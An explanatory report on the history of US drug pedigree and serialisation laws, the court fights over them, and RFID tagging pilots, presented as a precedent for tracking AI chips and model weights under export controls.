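# Drug Serialisation and Pedigree Records as a Precedent for Tracking AI Chips and Model Weights

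## What drug tracing and AI tracking try to do

Drug tracing means keeping records that show a pharmacist, a manufacturer or an investigator where a package of medicine came from and who has owned it since. The United States has had drug-tracing laws since the late 1980s. Since 2022 the US government has also restricted where certain computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI) may go, so it now also needs to know what happens to these small, valuable objects after the first sale. Proposed registers of AI chips, and proposed records of the AI models that companies train on them, would use many of the tools that the drug trade has been trying to make work for more than three decades, above all serial numbers and ownership records.

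### The secondary market in medicines

Manufacturers sell most American medicines to very large wholesalers, which sell them to pharmacies and hospitals. Florida's *First Interim Report of the Seventeenth Statewide Grand Jury* (2003) put the industry's 2001 shipments at about $172 billion. Some 54 percent went to wholesalers, and the three largest took about nine-tenths of that. The remaining tenth, roughly $9 billion on those figures, went to several thousand smaller firms that make up the secondary wholesale market. A secondary wholesaler buys mostly from other wholesalers and usually has no standing contract with the manufacturer.

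Much of this trade is ordinary discounting. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medicines regulator, described how it works in a 2001 report to Congress, *The Prescription Drug Marketing Act*. A manufacturer that wants to meet a quarterly sales goal cuts its price for a few weeks. A secondary wholesaler buys heavily, then offers the stock to other wholesalers, including the largest ones, for less than the manufacturer's regular price. Secondary wholesalers also supply some rural pharmacies that the larger firms do not serve, as the Institute of Medicine noted in *Countering the Problem of Falsified and Substandard Drugs* (2013).

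A box of medicine that is cheap because of a sale looks the same as one that is cheap because somebody stole it. The grand jury heard of drugs stolen from trucks and hospitals, drugs from abroad, and drugs that clinics had bought at a special discount and secretly resold. The *Second Interim Report of the Seventeenth Statewide Grand Jury* also described large numbers of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, diverting tens of millions of dollars' worth of medicines. The grand jury concluded that diverted stock explained many of the low prices in the secondary market, but admitted that it could not measure the share and thought the amount of tainted medicine was probably small. Its reports are therefore better evidence of how the trade worked than of how much of it involved diverted or tainted drugs.

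Each step in this example comes from the grand jury's account. A manufacturer sells a 2,000-unit bottle of Epogen, an injectable drug for anaemia, to a large wholesaler, which delivers it to a clinic at the clinic's discount price. The clinic quietly resells it to a small wholesaler. That firm sells it to another, which sells it to a large wholesaler that is short of stock. Warehouse staff shelve it beside bottles that came straight from the factory, and nobody can then tell them apart. A pharmacy orders Epogen, receives this bottle and assumes that it came from the manufacturer through that last wholesaler alone.

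Even if the drug inside is good, a small wholesaler could replace the label with one that reads 40,000 units. A box that sold for $258 would then sell for $4,570, and the patient would receive a twentieth of the labelled dose. Investigators from Florida and Texas seized more than 1,000 boxes of Procrit, a sister brand of Epogen, that someone had relabelled in this way. The Texas wholesaler that held them had ownership papers. Investigators followed those papers from Texas to Miami, to Utah and to a defunct firm in California, then telephoned the manufacturer, which had never sold that strength to that firm. The check took less than an hour, but the wholesaler had not made it.

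The same channel that carries diverted medicine also carries fakes. The trade calls mixing the two "salting". The Institute of Medicine pointed out that a respectable wholesaler can do this unknowingly by buying bad stock and repackaging it under authentic labels.

### Diversion and counterfeiting

Diversion is the movement of a genuine item out of its permitted channel, to a buyer or place that the rules exclude. A counterfeit is an item that someone falsely presents as the genuine maker's product. People often confuse the two because they occur together, but they call for different defences. A good enough examination of a counterfeit will expose it. In 2012, for example, American doctors bought vials of the cancer drug Avastin that contained salt and starch but no active ingredient, which any laboratory could have established. A diverted vial has the right molecule, label and number, so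 it passes every test of genuineness and can be identified only by its history.

US drug law defines diversion somewhat more narrowly. FDA's *Definitions of Suspect Product and Illegitimate Product for Verification Obligations* (2023) defines a diverted product as one that left the American supply chain and came back in, for instance after a pharmacy had dispensed it to a patient, or one with a foreign-market label that someone brought into the American chain. It defines theft separately. A relabelled bottle of real Epogen would seem to be both diverted and counterfeit, since the new label carries the maker's name without the maker's consent.

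Both of FDA's cases concern goods coming in, and the pharmacist at the end of the chain does not want the diverted bottle and will refuse it if given a usable record. With AI chips, the concern is goods going out to a final buyer who wants the diverted item and knows what it is. Drug tracing relies on buyers to check, so this difference affects nearly everything a tracing system can achieve.

### Four aims of a tracing system

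"Traceability" covers at least four separate aims, and a system can do well at one while failing at another.

The first aim is to establish that an item is genuine. The usual tool is serialisation, which means giving each package or device its own number. An older tool, the lot number, identifies only a whole production batch. Under current US rules, the code on a medicine package contains a serial number, a lot number, a product number and an expiry date, as Doerfler (2026) explains in *The Pharmaceutical Industry's Track-and-Trace Test*. The numbering has to keep up with a volume of 10 million units a day, according to the HDA Research Foundation's *96th Edition HDA Factbook* (2025), a survey from the distributors' trade association.

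An identifier helps only if it stays with the right object. The link between a physical item or file and the identifier in its record is called the binding, and on a medicine package it is usually ink on cardboard. FDA (2025) reported in December that counterfeit pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic had entered the legitimate supply chain under lot number PAR1229, which authentic pens also carry. Pharmacists could distinguish the two only by the position of the text on the label. In 2023, the agency seized thousands of counterfeit units and warned pharmacies to look for one particular serial number, which suggests that the counterfeiters had printed the same number on many pens.

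A genuine item may also have been altered or damaged since it left the factory. FDA's *Combating Counterfeit Drugs* (2004) accordingly treated tamper-evident packaging and authentication technology as separate subjects. Tamper-evident seals address part of the problem, but poor storage is harder to detect because the seals don't show whether a drug got too warm. Epogen, for example, has to stay between 36°F and 46°F, and hard shaking alone can ruin it.

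A third aim is to establish who has owned the item. A pedigree does this by listing every sale and owner from the manufacturer to the present holder. The federal rule that FDA published in 1999 required a pedigree to include the drug's name, dosage, container size, number of containers and lot number, together with the date of each earlier transaction and the name and address of every party to it. As Shope points out in *Towards Global Harmonization* (2025), the present law, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 (DSCSA), counts only a change of ownership as a transaction. A company can therefore move a pallet between two of its own warehouses without adding to the transaction history.

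A fourth aim is to know where an item is now. A pedigree does not guarantee this, since a wholesaler can hold a flawless pedigree for a case of medicine that was stolen from its loading dock last night. The Institute of Medicine distinguished tracing, which works backwards through an item's past locations, from tracking, which follows it forwards.

### AI chips, training compute and model weights

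AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Manufacturers mount several in a server, and operators fill data centres with servers, which they use themselves or rent out over the internet. An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called model weights. Training, the most demanding work the chips do, adjusts these weights little by little until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model.

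Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the training took. People in the field also use "compute" loosely for the chips themselves. The estimate is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent of full speed for 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The total is 4 × 10^24 operations. An outsider has little hope of directly observing how fast the chips ran or for how long. But chips are physical objects that somebody manufactured and shipped, so they are the natural thing for a government to count.

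The US government's interest is mainly military and strategic. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted exports of advanced computing chips on national security grounds, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the long-run purpose as limiting the compute that companies headquartered in China can obtain for building and running the most advanced models. Such a rule works only if chips stay where the exporter said they would go. Smugglers have moved chips onward, and in November 2026 BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

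Tracking AI chips involves two complications with no real parallel in medicine. First, the rules on which sales are permitted keep changing. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review, so an inspector has to judge each sale by the rule in force on its date. Second, people can use a chip remotely without ever possessing it. The November 2026 rule also covers data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, because, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), such arrangements could circumvent the limits on physical shipment. None of the four aims covers this problem, since a chip can remain with its lawful owner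 in the building its record names and still do the work the rule was meant to prevent.

Weights have been regulated for less time. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and it removed the control in November 2026. Records of weights are still useful because a customer may want to know that a file is the one the developer released, and a developer may need to show how it trained a model.

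### Hashes and digital signatures

Paper pedigrees were easy to forge. Electronic records can do better with the help of two tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and it changes if any part of the data changes. One common method, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. A wholesaler that notes the hash of a sales record on Monday can recalculate it on Friday to check whether someone has altered the record, for example by changing 10 boxes to 100. This check fails if the forger can also change the noted hash, since anyone can calculate a new one for the altered record.

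A digital signature shows who approved a record. The signer makes it with a secret key, and anybody can check it with a matching public key. In a toy version with small numbers, the signer keeps the number 7 secret and publishes the numbers 3 and 33. Say the hash of a sales record is 4. The signer multiplies seven 4s together, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A buyer multiplies three 16s together, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If a forger had altered the record so that its hash became 5, the buyer's remainder of 4 would not match it. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so in practice nobody can work out the secret key from the public one.

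Digital signatures and hashes can't make a false record true. The defunct California firm in the Procrit case could have signed its false sales history with flawless cryptography, and the signature would have proved only that the firm had signed it. Nor can these tools attach a record to a bottle. Model weights are tied much more closely to their record, because the hash is computed from the file itself rather than printed on a removable label. But a perfect copy has the same hash as the original, so an inspector can use a match to identify the model in a file but not to learn how many other copies exist.

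### Medicines, chips and weights compared

The table compares drugs, AI chips and model weights. The Epogen prices come from the grand jury and date from about 2003, and the number of wholesalers comes from FDA's 2001 report. The number of suppliers and the time in stock are 2024 figures for distributors, from Chain Drug Review's *Pharmaceutical distributors report growth despite tight margins*. The entries for chips and weights are general descriptions.

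| | Medicines | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit value | Varies widely; a box of Epogen sold for $258 or $4,570, depending on the labelled strength | High for a chip, higher for a complete server | Very costly to create; an extra copy costs almost nothing |
| Makers | Many; distributors bought from 1,429 manufacturers | A few leading designers, relying on very few factories | A few developers of the largest models; many who modify published ones |
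| Resellers | More than 6,500 US wholesalers | Server makers, distributors and second-hand dealers | For published weights, anyone with a website; closed weights are not ordinary goods for resale |
| Working life | Until use or the expiry date; about 22 days in a distributor's stock | Years, sometimes under several owners | No physical wear; newer models make old ones less useful |
| Can it answer a query? | No; staff must scan the package | Yes, if it has power, a connection and suitable built-in functions | Not as a stored file; the computer that runs it can |
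| Can someone copy it? | The label easily, the drug with more effort | Not without an advanced chip factory | Yes, perfectly |

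## Pedigree documents and the laws that required them, 1987 to 2013

Congress first required drug pedigrees in the Prescription Drug Marketing Act of 1987, which President Reagan signed in April 1988. A House investigation had found that secondary wholesalers handled most of the counterfeit, stolen and expired medicines it came across. The Act banned the sale of free samples, stopped hospitals from reselling most drugs they had bought, and allowed only the manufacturer to re-import an American drug except in emergencies. It also required wholesalers to obtain state licences, and its pedigree requirement applied to trade among them.

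### The 1987 Act and its exemption

A wholesaler that was not an "authorized distributor of record" had to give its buyer a statement identifying each earlier sale of the drug. In a guidance letter of August 1988, FDA asked that the statement include the name and address of the source, the date of sale, and the drug's identity, strength, container size, number of containers and lot numbers. Congress amended the Act in 1992 to require the names and addresses of everyone involved in each earlier transaction.

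Manufacturers and authorised distributors did not have to provide a pedigree. An authorised distributor was a wholesaler with an "ongoing relationship" with the manufacturer. The Act did not define that phrase, as FDA noted in later guidance. The 1988 letter suggested looking for a written agreement as well as actual sales. Many wholesalers decided that sales alone were enough and considered themselves exempt.

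The exemption suited the drug trade as Congress pictured it in 1987, with medicine moving from the manufacturer through one authorised distributor to a pharmacy. A pharmacist would have learned very little from a pedigree for that chain. But large wholesalers also bought from small ones. In its 2001 report to Congress, FDA gave the example of one of the five largest wholesalers, which had bought about $16 billion of stock in 2000, some $350 million of it from sellers other than manufacturers.

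Four sales are enough to show the effect:

1. A thief sells 100 stolen bottles to a small wholesaler.
2. The small wholesaler sells them to a large authorised distributor, with a false pedigree that the distributor doesn't check.
3. The authorised distributor sells them to a second small wholesaler. It is exempt, so it passes on no pedigree.
4. The second small wholesaler sells them to a pharmacy, with a pedigree that begins at the authorised distributor.

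Every line of the last pedigree is true, but the pharmacist sees a well-known company at the top and has no reason to suspect that the bottles had an earlier history. FDA described the exemption as "wiping the slate clean" each time a drug passed through an authorised distributor.

In its 1988 letter, FDA said that a pedigree could start with "the manufacturer or authorized distributor of record". Wholesalers took this to mean the most recent authorised distributor in the chain, and worked on that basis for years. FDA later explained that it had meant the distributor to which the manufacturer first sold the drug.

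### The 1999 rule and its delays

FDA tried to close the gap with regulations it proposed in 1994 and finalised in December 1999 as *Prescription Drug Marketing Act of 1987; Prescription Drug Amendments of 1992* (1999). Two provisions caused most of the trouble. A pedigree had to start with the manufacturer, and a wholesaler counted as authorised only if it had a written agreement with the manufacturer.

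Small wholesalers said that they could neither get written agreements from manufacturers nor provide full pedigrees. One told an FDA hearing in October 2000 that it had asked 59 manufacturers for written agreements. Seven agreed, one refused and 51 did not reply. Without an agreement, the firm needed a full pedigree for everything it resold, but it bought much of its stock from authorised distributors, which did not have to supply one. The wholesalers warned that the rule could stop as many as 4,000 firms from selling many of their drugs.

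The large distributors could have solved this by providing the records voluntarily, but they said it would cost too much. Their trade association told FDA that a typical distribution centre stocked about 14,000 prescription products, with an average of three lots of each, and processed 14,600 order lines a day. It estimated that tracking lots would cost $1 million per centre per year, or $200 million for its members. Yet the large distributors wanted small wholesalers to keep providing pedigrees, which they used to help decide what to buy.

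Manufacturers supported the rule, which did not require them to provide pedigrees. The consumer group Public Citizen also supported it, but urged FDA to work with Congress to close what it called a "serious loophole" by requiring authorised distributors to provide pedigrees too.

FDA agreed that the exemption for authorised distributors undermined the pedigree, but only Congress could remove it. The agency could change the definition of an authorised distributor, and it considered including any wholesaler that had made two purchases from the manufacturer within 24 months. That would have helped many small firms by exempting them, but even fewer drugs would have had a pedigree.

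In May 2000 FDA postponed the disputed provisions until October 2001. It delayed them three more times, and in 2004 it announced a fifth delay, until 1 December 2006.

### RxUSA v. HHS

Seven secondary wholesalers, led by RxUSA Wholesale of New York, sued FDA and its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), in September 2006, according to Citeline's *Drug pedigree rule on hold*. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block the rule until a trial. To get one, they had to show that the rule would do them irreparable harm and that they had a better than even chance of winning.

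FDA argued that blocking the rule would not help the wholesalers, because the Act already required a pedigree back to the manufacturer. In *RxUSA Wholesale, Inc. v. Department of Health & Human Services* (2006), District Judge Joanna Seybert took this as an admission that the harm was real and that the two sides disagreed only about whether the rule or the Act caused it.

On the second, a magistrate judge had advised Seybert that the Act's different treatment of the two kinds of wholesaler was irrational and therefore probably unconstitutional. She disagreed, because she thought Congress had good reason to demand pedigrees from the firms that had handled most of the bad drugs. FDA's rule, however, looked arbitrary to her. It was meant to complete the pedigree, but unauthorised wholesalers could not obtain the full history, so the rule would drive them out of the business. Only authorised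 distributors would remain, and since they were exempt, American medicines would have no pedigrees at all.

FDA appealed and lost. In July 2008 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in *Department of Health & Human Services v. Rxusa Wholesale, Inc* (2008) that the words "each prior sale, purchase, or trade" did not settle how far back a pedigree must go. The judges also gave weight to the industry's twenty years of reliance on the 1988 letter. They stressed that they were reviewing a provisional order whose findings would not bind a later trial.

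After the injunction, unauthorised wholesalers still had to provide a pedigree with every wholesale sale, as Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA Promises to Fight Pedigree Injunction* pointed out, and in practice it went back to the last authorised distributor. FDA's 2011 *Removal of Certain Requirements Related to Prescription Drug Marketing Act* proposed deleting the blocked provision. The difficulty was that the law required a complete history from the smallest firms but let the largest ones withhold it. Neither court had found that a complete pedigree was unworkable.

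### Florida and California

Two states meanwhile wrote stronger laws. Governor Jeb Bush signed Florida's pedigree law in 2003, the year of the Florida grand jury's first report, as a Florida wholesaler recalled in an interview with SupplyChainBrain. The law took effect in July 2006, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Drug Pedigree Standard Established*.

Wholesalers that had to state the history of each lot under the law could no longer shelve bottles from different lots together. Industry sources told Drug Topics that separating them had quadrupled the storage space Florida distribution centres needed. The state's pharmacy association complained of disrupted supplies and said that some generic drugs now cost pharmacies more than insurers paid for them. These complaints come from firms that bore the costs, but they fit what the large distributors had predicted in 2000.

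California's law required an electronic record of every change in a drug's ownership, from the manufacturer's sale to the pharmacy or other party that supplied the patient. GS1's *California Pedigree Law* (2013), a presentation by the organisation that manages barcode standards, adds that the record had to track each drug by the smallest package the manufacturer sold. The law thus required both serialisation and a complete pedigree.

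In March 2008 the state's pharmacy board moved the deadline from January 2009 to January 2011. Forcinio (2008) wrote in *Saved by the Delay* that few firms could have met the earlier date. One of them was the wholesaler H.D. Smith, which had been running trials since 2005. A later timetable gave manufacturers until January 2015 to number half of their products and until January 2016 to number the rest. Wholesalers had to follow in July 2016 and pharmacies in July 2017.

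Sealed cases were one of the hardest problems. Suppose a manufacturer packs 48 numbered bottles in a case and records their numbers, a step called aggregation. A wholesaler can open the case and scan all 48, which is slow, or scan the case's label and assume that the manufacturer's list is right, which the trade calls inference. If the packing line mixed up two bottles, a wholesaler using inference will sign a false statement in good faith. In April 2013 GS1 still listed inference and aggregation among the industry's difficulties, along with digital signatures, repackaged drugs and old stock without numbers.

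### The nested electronic pedigree

By then the industry had a common format for such records. In January 2007 EPCglobal, a standards body within GS1, ratified what became known as the Drug Pedigree Messaging Standard. GS1's *EPCglobal Inc ratifies Electronic Pedigree Standard* names Florida's law as the standard's initial focus, though other states could use it too. The standard specified how to create, add to and sign a pedigree, but companies could send the file over various kinds of connection, according to RFID Journal's *EPCglobal Ratifies E-Pedigree Standard*.

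According to an Oracle software manual, a pedigree document identifies the drug by name, product code, strength, dosage form, container size and manufacturer. It also gives the lot number, expiry date, quantity and any serial numbers. It names the seller and buyer, records the seller's state licence number and the date and invoice number of the sale, and includes a digital signature.

The manufacturer signs a pedigree document that describes the drug and its first sale. Each buyer compares the document with the goods and countersigns it. When a buyer resells the drug, it puts the whole countersigned document inside a new one, adds the details of the new sale and signs again.

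Suppose a bottle has the serial number 5001, comes from lot L7 and has a strength of 2,000 units. The manufacturer sells it to a wholesaler called Ash, Ash sells it to a second wholesaler, Birch, and Birch sells it to a pharmacy.

| Document | Contents | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottle 5001, lot L7, 2,000 units; sale from manufacturer to Ash, 3 March | Manufacturer |
| 2 | All of document 1; Ash received the bottle on 5 March | Ash |
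| 3 | All of document 2; sale from Ash to Birch, 9 March | Ash |
| 4 | All of document 3; Birch received the bottle on 10 March | Birch |
| 5 | All of document 4; sale from Birch to the pharmacy, 16 March | Birch |
| 6 | All of document 5; the pharmacy received the bottle on 17 March | Pharmacy |

The pharmacy can check the five signatures inside document 5 before adding its own. With a paper pedigree, it would have had to make a series of phone calls or send faxes, as Inbound Logistics' *Pharmaceutical Logistics* explained. With an electronic one, software checks the signatures when it opens the file. The magazine called the electronic record "tamper-proof", but "tamper-evident" would be more accurate, since anyone can alter the file and the signatures will then no longer match.

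### What a forger can and cannot do

At the first sale, a forger without the manufacturer's secret key cannot produce document 1 for an invented bottle. The forger also cannot change 2,000 units to 40,000 on the real document, because the manufacturer's signature would fail verification. Copying the document unaltered is easy, but the copy names Ash as the buyer, and only Ash's key can sign the next document. Anyone who steals that key can sign as Ash until somebody notices.

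Suppose Ash is dishonest. It can't rewrite the manufacturer's statement, but it can print the number 5001 on a counterfeit bottle, send that to Birch with the genuine pedigree, and sell the real bottle for cash. It can also make several counterfeits and sell each to a different wholesaler with its own copy of the pedigree. All the signatures will be valid. The standard passes data directly from seller to buyer, as Healthcare Packaging explained in a comparison of pedigree systems, so Birch never sees the documents Ash sent to its other customers. Someone would have to compare the copies to detect the fraud.

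The fraud is easier still if the bottles have no serial numbers, and the standard did not require them, according to RFID Journal's *E-Pedigree Standard Ratified, Supports RFID*. Ash could use one pedigree for 100 bottles from lot L7 to sell 100 bottles to each of two customers. The customers could not detect this by comparing serial numbers, because the bottles would have none.

Birch, at the third sale, may want to hide that it bought from Ash. If Birch strips off the outer layers, the remaining document shows Ash as the owner, and Birch cannot sign a sale in Ash's name. It would need Ash's help, such as a signed record of a direct sale from Ash to the pharmacy. Birch can still enter a false date in its own part of the record and sign it.

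The pharmacy's countersignature is only as reliable as its inspection of the delivery. If a pharmacist signs for a carton without opening it, the record will list bottle 5001 as received even if the carton held something else.

A simpler option for a forger with a real wholesaler's licence is to start a false pedigree. Inbound Logistics noted that manufacturers did not always issue pedigrees, so a wholesaler could start one when it received a shipment from a manufacturer. For example, a third hypothetical wholesaler, Cedar, with a valid state licence and its own signing key, could buy stolen bottles, write that they came from the manufacturer on 3 March, and sign the pedigree. Its customers would add honest signatures, and the pharmacy's software would report no fault.

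Cedar cannot add the manufacturer's signature. A buyer that insists on one will refuse the bottles, and a buyer that calls the manufacturer will discover the lie, as investigators did in the Procrit case. Cedar's own signature still gives the police the name of a suspect, so the security experts who told Drug Topics that a pedigree beginning anywhere after manufacture was wasted effort went a little too far. But the signature will not deter a firm that plans to disappear. Fake pedigrees have also continued after the paper era. NABP (2025), the association of state pharmacy boards, still describes them in sales by licensed distributors.

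### Full pedigree or serial numbers alone

A pedigree on this model grows with each sale, and every buyer has to store all of it. Mark Harrison, director of the Cambridge Auto-ID Lab, argued in RFID Journal's *A New Approach to Pharmaceutical E-Pedigrees* (2012) that this placed a heavy burden on small pharmacies with little computing equipment. His lab and GS1 were developing an alternative in which each company would record events, such as the arrival of bottle 5001, and a shared service would check every new event against the bottle's history. Before a delivery arrived, the pharmacy would receive a list of the serial numbers that had passed the check.

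Such a service could catch Ash's duplicate sales, since it would have records of both. But it would depend on every company reporting promptly. *A Robust and Secure RFID-Based Pedigree System*, a 2006 paper on radio tags for medicines, had raised this objection to database checks, describing them as less robust to the errors companies inevitably make.

A cheaper possibility was to number the packages and leave out the ownership history. The manufacturer would keep a list of the numbers it had issued, and a pharmacist could check whether a bottle's number was on it. This would expose counterfeiters who invented numbers, but it would expose those who copied real ones only if somebody noticed repeated queries about the same number. It would do little against diversion, since a bottle that a clinic had secretly resold would pass the check. With a full pedigree, a buyer might catch that bottle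 by looking for the missing sale.

Small wholesalers had the most to lose from a full pedigree and criticised it most bluntly. Karen Moody, president of the wholesalers' National Coalition of Pharmaceutical Distributors, welcomed the RxUSA injunction and said that FDA's rules would have destroyed the coalition's members. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Injunction latest snag in FDA pedigree fiasco* (2007), Moody argued that counterfeiters could easily get around the pedigree system, which gave "a false sense of security". Others at the 2000 hearing had said that wholesalers' existing sales records were enough to trace a bad drug.

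Those records are much more useful to an investigator who already knows that something is wrong than to a pharmacist deciding whether to accept a delivery. FDA had conceded in 2001 that criminals sometimes falsified pedigrees, but maintained that having to produce one made their work harder and gave the police a trail to follow.

Manufacturers backed the pedigree in 2000, when other companies would have had to write it, but California's law would have required manufacturers to number every package and sign the first record. As Congress considered a national system, industry groups were looking at a way to link each drug to its manufacturer, while the FDA favoured a "comprehensive national track-and-trace system", according to Citeline's *Supply Chain Safety's Dual Visions*.

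In 2012 legislators dropped a tracing provision from a large FDA bill at the last minute. According to *PhRMA, GPhA Call for Revival of Pharmaceutical Track and Trace Measures* (Gaffney, 2013), they could not agree on who would pay, whether to track lots or single packages, or whether the system should work in real time. The following April, associations representing brand-name manufacturers, generic manufacturers and large distributors, which Gaffney described as unusual allies, jointly called for a national law. They cited three FDA warnings about counterfeit cancer drugs in the previous year and argued that criminals exploited the differences between state laws. They also had a commercial reason to hurry, because California's first deadline was 21 months away.

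The DSCSA, a national law that President Obama signed on 27 November 2013, overrode California's pedigree requirements before any of the deadlines in the state's final timetable had arrived. It also replaced the federal pedigree. According to FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Product Tracing Requirements Frequently Asked Questions*, the pedigree provision of the 1987 Act stopped applying on 1 January 2015, the day manufacturers were due to start issuing pedigrees under California's law.

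## Radio-frequency tags on medicine packages

An electronic pedigree for single bottles requires someone to read each bottle's serial number at every sale. In the early 2000s FDA and much of the drug industry expected that radio tags would be used for this. FDA postponed the federal pedigree rule in 2004 to wait for the tags, because companies had told the agency that they would have electronic tracing in place by 2007.

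### How a passive tag works

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a chip joined to a flat antenna, thin enough to fit inside a paper label. The drug companies used "passive" tags, which have no battery. *DSCSA Pilot for Kit Check and Sandoz* (Kress-Spatz, 2020) describes how a reader emits radio waves, every tag in range sends back a number, and the reader collects the numbers in a list. The waves also power the chip, so a tag that is too far away or behind metal sends nothing.

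The number on a medicine's tag is normally an Electronic Product Code (EPC), which the manufacturer assigns to one bottle, case or pallet. In Pharma Manufacturing's *Purdue Pharma Blazes a Trail for Drug Security*, an official at Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, compared the code to a licence plate because it has little value until software connects it with other data. For example, when a pharmacist's reader picks up code 7001, the pharmacy's computer sends it to a database, which returns the drug, its strength, its lot and the wholesaler that bought it from the manufacturer. If the database has no record of 7001, or lists it as dispensed last month, the pharmacist has a reason to refuse the bottle.

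A printed barcode can carry the same code as a radio tag for little more than the price of the ink. But a scanner needs a clear line of sight to a barcode, and a sealed case hides the bottles inside. Radio waves pass through cardboard, so a wholesaler could in principle read all 48 bottles in a case as it passed on a conveyor. This would have spared California's wholesalers the choice between opening every case and trusting the manufacturer's list.

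### The 2007 forecast

In February 2004, the FDA's task force on counterfeit drugs published a timetable for tracking medicine packages. Companies would run trials that year and start putting serial numbers on the drugs counterfeiters were most likely to copy in 2005. By the end of 2007, every pallet and case and most single packages would have a code, and all manufacturers, wholesalers, chain pharmacies and hospitals would be able to read them. The task force thought RFID was the most likely technology, but said some products might use two-dimensional barcodes, which hold much more data than striped ones.

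Two years later FDA (2006) admitted that the industry would most likely miss the target, and declined to set another. Vendors had told the agency their equipment was ready, but manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies were slow to adopt it. Companies pointed to unfinished standards, doubts about accuracy, disputes over who would own the data, and a lack of evidence on how radio waves affected liquid and biological medicines. Some thought widespread use could take ten years. FDA still called RFID the most promising technology, but chose not to require it and accepted that two-dimensional barcodes could also work.

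### What the pilots found

Purdue began putting radio-frequency tags on 100-tablet bottles of OxyContin in the autumn of 2004, for the wholesaler H.D. Smith and the retailer Wal-Mart. According to Pharma Manufacturing, Purdue spent about $2 million equipping its plants and 30 to 50 cents on each tag, without calculating a financial return. Between 20 and 30 percent of the labels from its suppliers had read failures, so Purdue tested the tags repeatedly before any bottle left the plant.

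The tags soon improved. In Healthcare Packaging's *Purdue Pharma states its case for RFID*, a manager reported that by the time Purdue had tagged two million bottles, 99.983 percent of the tags worked after packaging. The company preferred RFID because it needed no line of sight, but was considering a two-dimensional barcode as a backup because many of its trading partners thought barcodes were more realistic for the time being.

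Pfizer chose Viagra for its pilot because it was the world's most frequently counterfeited product, according to *Enhancing Patient Safety* (Hollander, 2006). A packaging line in Amboise, France, wrote a code to each bottle's radio-frequency tag and printed the same code on the label as a two-dimensional barcode. Machines then packed 48 bottles in a case and sent it through a tunnel of antennas that read every bottle tag and the tag on the case.

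Pfizer published its failure rates in RFID Journal's *Viagra RFID* (2007), after 14 months and several million bottles. The line rejected 5 bottles in 1,000 because of the radio tag and 3 in 1,000 because of the two-dimensional barcode. The tunnel missed one or more bottle codes in only 4 of every 10,000 cases. The cases had higher-frequency tags with a longer range, and 3 in 100 of these failed, not counting some kinds of fault. Pfizer concluded that bottles should have both a short-range tag and a printed code. *Pfizer's Pedigree & RFID Pilots* (Marsh, 2008) reported that the company tagged only the cases and pallets for its arthritis drug Celebrex.

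These good results come from a production line where engineers had fixed the position of every antenna and removed the bad tags beforehand. Wholesalers had a harder time. In a 2004 trial with a dozen leading companies, readers picked up 95 percent of tags in the easiest group, which typically had fewer than 48 bottles to a case, and 80 to 85 percent in larger cases. Packaging World's *Project Jumpstart* also reports that a case took three to five minutes on average to read at the warehouses of the wholesaler Cardinal Health. More than 99.9 percent of the tags still worked when the companies got them back; the difficulty lay in reading them through tightly packed bottles.

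Cardinal ran its own trial in 2006, following two products from the packaging line to a pharmacy. The table gives some of the read rates from PharmTech's *Cardinal Health Reports on RFID Pilot* (2006).

| Reading point | Bottle tags, product A | Bottle tags, product B | Case tags, product A | Case tags, product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing bottles into a case | 96.9% | 99.7% | 91.8% | 100% |
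| Full pallet leaving the packaging plant | 9.2% | 14.3% | 82.3% | 100% |
| Full pallet arriving at the warehouse | 7.8% | 9.5% | 76.3% | 100% |
| Single case arriving at the warehouse | 92.1% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 100% |

Results also varied in the plastic totes that carry mixed orders to pharmacies. Cardinal read 99.5 percent of bottle tags in totes during its quality check, 46.1 percent at the shipping dock and 85.8 percent at the pharmacy. ProFood World's *Drug companies on different frequencies on RFID* reports that at pharmacies in H.D. Smith's pilot, somebody had to tilt each tote until the tags lined up with the reader. Cardinal still judged the technology feasible, provided that read rates rose above 99 percent and barcodes served as a backup.

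### Reading 48 tags at once

Even 99 percent would have left a wholesaler with many incomplete cases. Suppose a reader has a 0.99 chance of picking up each tag, and a failure on one tag makes a failure on another no more likely. The chance of reading all 48 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 48 times:

0.99^48 ≈ 0.62

In about 38 of every 100 cases, the reader would therefore miss some bottles, usually one or two. At a read rate of 95 percent per tag, it would read every bottle in only 8 or 9 cases in 100. A wholesaler that wanted complete readings from 99 cases in 100 would need a rate of about 99.98 percent per tag, roughly what Purdue achieved in its own plant. Pallets are even harder to read completely, because one could hold more than 5,000 packages, according to Pfizer. At 99.99 percent per tag, a reader would get all 5,000 only about 61 percent of the time.

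In practice, read failures cluster, because a tag in the middle of a case or next to foil is more likely to fail than one at the edge. For the same average read rate, the scanner therefore reads every tag in more cases than it would if failures were independent. But when it misses a tag, scanning the case again may not help, since the same tag will probably fail again.

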